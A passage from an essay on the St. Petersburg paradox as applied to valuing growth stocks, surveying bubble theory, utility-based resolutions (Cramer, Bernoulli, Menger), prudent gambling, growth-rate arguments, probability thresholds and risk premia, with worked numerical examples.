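All these calculations hold i constant while g varies. In a whole economy that may be impossible, because somebody has to buy the share, and buyers can't spend more than they have. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, work this out in a very simple economy without uncertainty. People live for two periods, earn an income only when young, and can save for old age only by buying the share from the old. They prefer to save a fixed fraction of their income whatever the return.

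The price of the share then equals the total savings of the young. If they earn 200 and save half, the price is 100, whatever the future dividends are. The interest rate follows from share prices and dividends, as the return buyers earn when they collect the next dividend and sell.

Suppose incomes grow by 10 percent per period, while the dividend starts at 1 and grows by 7 percent. The price grows with incomes, from 100 to 110 to 121. The first buyers pay 100 and get back 111, a return of 11 percent. Later returns fall towards 10 percent but never below it, so the discount rate stays above the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grew by 12 percent instead, the price would still start at 100 rather than being infinite. Returns would rise each period, and the dividends discounted at those returns would have a total present value of exactly 100.

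With 7 percent growth, the dividends are worth only about 28. Buyers pay the other 72 because they can count on the next generation, with its higher income, to pay still more. Economists call this excess of the price over the present value of the dividends a bubble. It is the reverse of Durand's problem, in which the dividends seem worth more than any price.

The theorem extends this to a broad class of economies. It depends on three long-run rates: the growth rate of the economy, the growth rate of dividends, and the interest rate that would prevail if people could not trade the asset. If dividends grow faster than that interest rate but more slowly than the economy, the price must contain a bubble that stays large relative to the economy.

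The proof uses Durand's infinite sum. Suppose the price equalled the present value of the dividends. The price would then grow only as fast as the dividends and become negligible relative to people's incomes. Trade in the asset would hardly matter, so the interest rate would approach its no-trade level, which is below the growth rate of dividends. But at that rate the dividends have an infinite present value, and no equilibrium price can be infinite. So the price cannot equal their present value. Hirano and Toda give land as an example. If productivity grows faster in industries that need mainly labour than in those that need land, wages outgrow rents and land prices must contain a bubble.

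The condition does not cover a company that outgrows the economy. Hirano and Toda (2025), in *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, cite an earlier result that bubbles can't arise if total dividends remain a substantial share of the economy, and add that they can't arise if the price-dividend ratio stays below some limit. The condition also depends on what the interest rate would be if people didn't trade shares and land, which nobody can observe because they do.

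The theorem also does not describe a boom and a crash. In *Bubble Economics*, Hirano and Toda (2023) explain that without uncertainty a bubble is permanent and nobody expects it to burst. They take people's expectations as given and say that a bubble may collapse if those expectations change. In their simple economy, a buyer who expected dividends to grow faster than the discount rate forever would be wrong about the discount rate, even if he was right about the dividends.

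## Do diminishing utility, prudence or aversion to risk give a finite price?

Even if Peter can always pay and growth never slows, Paul may have good reasons to value the payments at less than their expected amount. Durand collected several such reasons from the literature on the coin game and asked what they would mean for the price of a share.

### Cramer's 13 ducats and Bernoulli's 3, 4 and 6

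In a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli later printed, Cramer valued money by its usefulness, or utility. He said the vast prizes for a very late head would please him no more than ten or twenty million ducats. He therefore assumed that utility rises in proportion to money up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) ducats and then stays constant. (Chew and the English translation of Bernoulli both print the number with an extra 6.) The first 24 tosses add half a ducat each, or 12 in all. The first head comes after the 24th toss with probability 1/2²⁴, and Cramer values all those games at 2²⁴ ducats, which adds one more ducat for a total of 13.

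He preferred a second version, with no ceiling, in which utility is the square root of the amount, so that four times the money gives twice the pleasure. The average utility of the game is then

√1/2 + √2/4 + √4/8 + √8/16 + …

Each term is 1/√2 times the one before, so the sum is (1/2)/(1 − 1/√2), or about 1.71. The sure amount with the same utility is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 ducats. Cramer thought this was closer to what ordinary people would pay than 13 ducats.

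Bernoulli also took account of what Paul already owns. He assumed that the utility of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to a person's fortune, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. If Paul starts with a ducats, the game is worth

(a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × … − a.

The game is worth about 3 ducats to the player if he has 10, about 4 if he has 100, and about 6 if he has 1,000. Beyond that, each doubling of his fortune adds only about half a ducat to the game's value, so he would need nearly 300 billion ducats for it to be worth 20 to him.

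Nicolas Bernoulli objected that his cousin's theory might settle what the chance is worth to Paul, but not what a judge should set as a fair price between two players. The same difficulty arises with shares, which have one market price for rich and poor buyers alike.

### The same rules applied to Peter, Inc.

On the chance reading, Paul collects growing dividends until the first head. After n tails his total has grown roughly in line with (1 + g)ⁿ, so its square root grows in line with (√(1 + g))ⁿ, while the chance of getting that far is 1/(1 + i)ⁿ. Average square-root utility is therefore finite only if

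√(1 + g) < 1 + i.

With i at 7 percent, the limit on g is 1.07² − 1, or about 14.5 percent. With logarithmic utility, the average utility is finite for every constant growth rate, because each further tail adds a roughly fixed amount to the logarithm of Paul's total and is less likely than the one before by a constant percentage.

The table uses a first dividend of 1 dollar and an i of 7 percent. The square-root column leaves out Paul's other wealth, as Cramer did, and the last column assumes that he has 1,000 dollars. The figures show what the share is worth to Paul if he already holds it. The most he would pay for it is somewhat less.

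| Growth rate | Expected value | Value with square-root utility | Value with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $22 | $38 |
| 7% | infinite | $33 | $61 |
| 10% | infinite | $85 | $120 |
| 14% | infinite | $6,500 | $251 |
| 20% | infinite | infinite | $577 |

Square-root utility only raises the growth threshold from 7 to 14.5 percent, and the price is as unstable just below the new threshold as it was just below the old one. Logarithmic utility gives a finite price even with the uncertain growth rates for which Pesaran and colleagues found an infinite one, because the average logarithm of the dividend rises only in proportion to time. But that price depends on the buyer's wealth. At 7 percent growth, the share is worth $37 to someone with 100 dollars, $91 to someone with 10,000, and $154 to a millionaire.

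Durand made the same point about the certain-dividend reading, arguing that an investor with diminishing utility must scale down the huge dividends of the remote future. If Paul takes the utility of each dividend separately and discounts that utility at i, the limits on growth are the same as above.

### Menger's objection

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the paradox returns for any utility function without an upper bound, because Peter can raise the prizes enough to offset Paul's diminishing utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ dollars and so on. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same numbers as the prizes in the ordinary game.

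A dividend stream can do the same. Let Peter, Inc. pay e^(1.07ᵗ) dollars in year t, where e is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of that dividend is 1.07ᵗ, and the chance that the dividends stop right after it is about 0.065/1.07ᵗ. Each possible length of the game therefore adds at least 0.065 to the average logarithm of Paul's final wealth, and the total is infinite. The dividend starts at $2.92 and rises by 7.8 percent the next year. It reaches $48 by year 20 and more than $6 trillion by year 50.

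This objection is serious against logarithmic utility as a general theory of choice, but weaker against its use on Durand's problem, where growth is constant. A company whose growth rate kept rising would also reach the limits of the economy much sooner.

The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, think Menger was wrong. They point out that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a buyer with logarithmic utility never pays a price that could leave him with nothing. However fast the prizes grow, he pays less than his wealth plus the smallest prize. They are right that this makes the price finite, but their calculation also implies that he should accept any price below that limit, which Menger could reasonably have called a paradox too. If Paul has $1,000, he should pay $999.99 for the stream just described, although about one time in 15 the first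 toss is heads and he is left with a cent.

### What a ceiling on utility costs

Menger's construction fails if utility is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed ceiling. The average utility then can't exceed the ceiling either, so no choice of prizes makes it infinite. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued for a ceiling on these grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Samuelson's *St. Petersburg Paradoxes* (1977) as making a similar point.

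The continuity axiom of utility theory gives another argument for a ceiling on utility. It requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a game of infinite utility, no such lottery exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes the lottery better than B, and without that chance the lottery is just A. Someone who accepts the axiom for every possible game must therefore accept a ceiling. But a person who believes that Peter's game has infinite utility has a reason to reject the axiom, so the argument is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

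A ceiling on utility makes people close to it refuse small risks of ruin even when the possible gain is enormous. Suppose that Paul's utility is x/(x + 1,000,000), where x is his wealth in dollars, so that the ceiling is 1. With 99 million dollars his utility is already 0.99, and he would refuse a 99 percent chance of any fortune, however large, if the other 1 percent meant losing everything. That may be sensible for private wealth. It is harder to accept for prizes that don't lose their appeal in the way money does, and the economist Robert Aumann suggested that some experiences, such as religious or aesthetic ones, might be like that. Durand's problem is a relatively favourable case for the ceiling because shares pay money.

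A ceiling may still leave the price absurdly high. If Cramer's ceiling of 2²⁴ applies to Paul's total dividends in dollars, the share is worth about $193 at 7 percent growth, and doubling the ceiling adds less than $10. At 10 percent growth the share is worth about $2,100, although Paul collects less than $16 in more than half of all games.

### Whitworth's prudent gambler

The nineteenth-century mathematician W. A. Whitworth wanted an answer that made no assumptions about utility, so he started from the risk of ruin. If A has 1 dollar and B has 10, and they bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them is broke, A loses 10 times out of 11. Whitworth said that a prudent gambler stakes a constant proportion of his resources on each venture instead of a constant amount.

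A gambler who always stakes the same fraction of his money can't go bankrupt, but fair bets gradually shrink his wealth. If he stakes a tenth each time, one win and one loss leave him with 1.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, of what he had. For him to break even, a win must add 11.1 percent to his money, or 100 percent if he stakes half. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives the same odds. Durand noticed that Whitworth, like Bernoulli, treats a dime bet by a man with 1 dollar as equivalent to a dollar bet by a man with 10.

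Durand took a lesson about diversification from Whitworth. The value of a risky venture depends on its odds and on how much of the buyer's wealth it ties up, so a prudent manager wants a higher return before putting a large part of a portfolio into one risky security. In an earlier example by Bernoulli, a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship and 7,033 if he divides them between two. As he divides them among more ships, the value approaches 7,200, the expected amount.

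When g is at or above i, a share's expected amount is infinite, so the price Paul should be willing to pay for it rises without limit as diversification makes each holding a smaller part of his wealth. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews a stronger result. For independent profits from certain distributions with an infinite mean, spreading a given stake more evenly improves the chance of exceeding any given amount, so even people who enjoy risk should diversify. (For such losses the advice is the opposite.) The total from Peter, Inc. nearly fits one of these distributions when g equals i, since its chance of reaching x dollars is 1/(1 + ix) for each possible total x. Whitworth's rule is therefore good advice on how much to invest in such a share, but the price it gives depends on the buyer's wealth and on how many similar shares are for sale.

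### Does growth over time justify the logarithm?

Peters and Gell-Mann also reach the logarithm without appealing to utility. In their example a person repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. The expected gain is 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so over a long series almost everyone loses about 5 percent a round. The expected value grows only because of a few very lucky players. They argue that an individual lives through only one series and should therefore maximise the growth rate of wealth over time. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, that rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth.

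Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, applied this to the coin game. The calculation is mathematically equivalent to using logarithmic utility, but its justification is different and does not support Cramer's square-root utility.

The economist Paul Samuelson had attacked this line of thought decades earlier in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted as Samuelson 2011). He accepted that the strategy with the highest growth rate will almost certainly finish ahead in a long enough series, but this doesn't mean everyone should prefer it, because the rare cases in which another strategy wins may matter more to some people. After 100 rounds of the coin bet, a player has about one chance in seven of being ahead, but the average outcome is more than 130 times the starting stake. Someone who values money in proportion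 to its amount would take the bet, and no theorem about long series shows that this is a mistake.

Samuelson seems right on the logic, but the growth rule has practical merits. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, credits it with maximising median wealth and reaching large goals in the shortest time, but warns that it can call for extremely large bets. Later work on growth is often more modest than that of Peters and Gell-Mann. In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), the right choice in the coin bet depends on the decisions the player expects to face afterwards. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) studies how the danger of hitting a lower limit on wealth changes the best stake, and expressly does not try to replace utility theory.

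Peters and Gell-Mann's argument is also difficult to apply to shares, because it assumes that a game takes the same time however many tosses it lasts. With Peter, Inc. each toss takes a year, and the runs that make the expected value infinite last for centuries. Paul can't play many such games one after another, so it is doubtful that he should price one game by the results of a long series.

### Ignoring very small chances

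Nicolas Bernoulli's own solution was to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. He suggested counting chances of 1 in 64 or less as zero, and the French mathematician d'Alembert suggested 1 in 128. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 because, according to mortality tables, a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the next day and didn't worry about it.

There is some evidence that people behave like this. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, asked people what they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum lengths. They offered the same for every version that allowed more than six tails, and in two further studies the offers stopped rising earlier. Each extra toss adds only half a unit to the expected value, so a small response would be hard to detect, but Neugebauer argued from a statistical power analysis that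 his samples supported the conclusion.

With g and i both at 7 percent, the chance of collecting a dividend falls below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 after year 136. Only the first 136 dividends then count, and each adds 93 cents, so the share is worth about $127. Under Nicolas Bernoulli's threshold, it is worth $57. If g rises to 10 percent, the share is worth about $1,400 under Buffon's threshold.

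The answer also depends on how Paul describes the outcomes. Suppose he considers the chance that the game ends on a particular toss, instead of the chance that he receives a particular dividend. Every ending after toss 96 has a chance below 1 in 10,000. If he ignores those endings, the share is worth about $75 instead of $127, with the same coin and threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme case of a shuffled pack of cards, in which every possible order is unlikely enough to ignore, yet one of them must occur.

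The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more careful rule. Each decision has some probability threshold, and a person may ignore outcomes less likely than that, because no real decision requires infinite precision. But the rule doesn't require anyone to ignore them, so a buyer can follow it, count every outcome, and still find the share worth any price.

If the dividends are treated as certain, ignoring small chances does not help, because the dividend of year 500 has a probability of 1. Paul would need a separate reason to disregard remote dates.

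### A higher discount rate for risk

Perhaps Paul dislikes risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed giving small chances less weight than their probability, for example by squaring the probability. For Peter, Inc., this replaces 1/(1 + i)ᵗ with 1/(1 + i)²ᵗ, which is the same as raising the discount rate from 7 to 14.49 percent. The share with 7 percent growth is then worth $13.35, but the price becomes infinite if growth reaches 14.49 percent, the same limit as for square-root utility. Buchak acknowledges that larger prizes can bring the paradox back.

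Eisdorfer and Giaccotto raise the discount rate in a way more familiar to investors. To their model of gradually slowing growth they add the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in which people demand a higher return on assets that tend to fall when the whole market falls. The price is finite if long-run growth is below

riskless rate + (market premium × beta)/(1 − φ) − s²/[2(1 − φ)²].

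Beta measures how strongly surprises in a company's growth move with the market, s is the typical size of those surprises, and φ is the fraction of any departure from average growth that carries over into the next year. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto assume a riskless rate of 3.7 percent, a market premium of 8.04 percent and an s² of 0.01. When φ is zero, growth returns to its average fastest, and betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give ceilings of 7.2, 11.2 and 15.3 percent.

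The risk premium, not the slowdown, lifts these ceilings above 3.7 percent. With a beta of 1, the premium adds 8.04 points and the last term of the formula subtracts 0.5. Slower reversion raises the ceiling when beta is 1, to 17.8 percent at φ = 0.5, because surprises that last longer make the share riskier. An investor whose discount rate already includes a risk premium gains almost nothing from the model, because at a rate of 3.7 plus 8.04 percent, the old condition that g must be below i already allows growth of up to 11.7 percent.

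### Durand's verdict

Durand thought that none of these proposals solved the problem. In the text that Chew reprints, he says that they "all involve changing the problem". Some put a cash value on a finite game, although the problem specifies an infinite one. Others value the utility of the payments instead of the cash, and still others ask what a prudent Paul should pay instead of what the game is worth.

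Durand did think these ideas helped to explain why a real Paul would refuse to pay much. He quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that we doubt Peter would pay, would not know what to do with so much money, and don't believe we would ever win it. Keynes also doubted that it is rational to risk a very large sum for an infinitely larger one that is infinitely unlikely. Durand thought any of these considerations could equally deter a buyer of growth stocks. But he saw "no great hope of a satisfactory solution" for growth stocks, because some of the world's best minds had worked on the Petersburg game for more than 200 years without finding an answer that everyone accepted.
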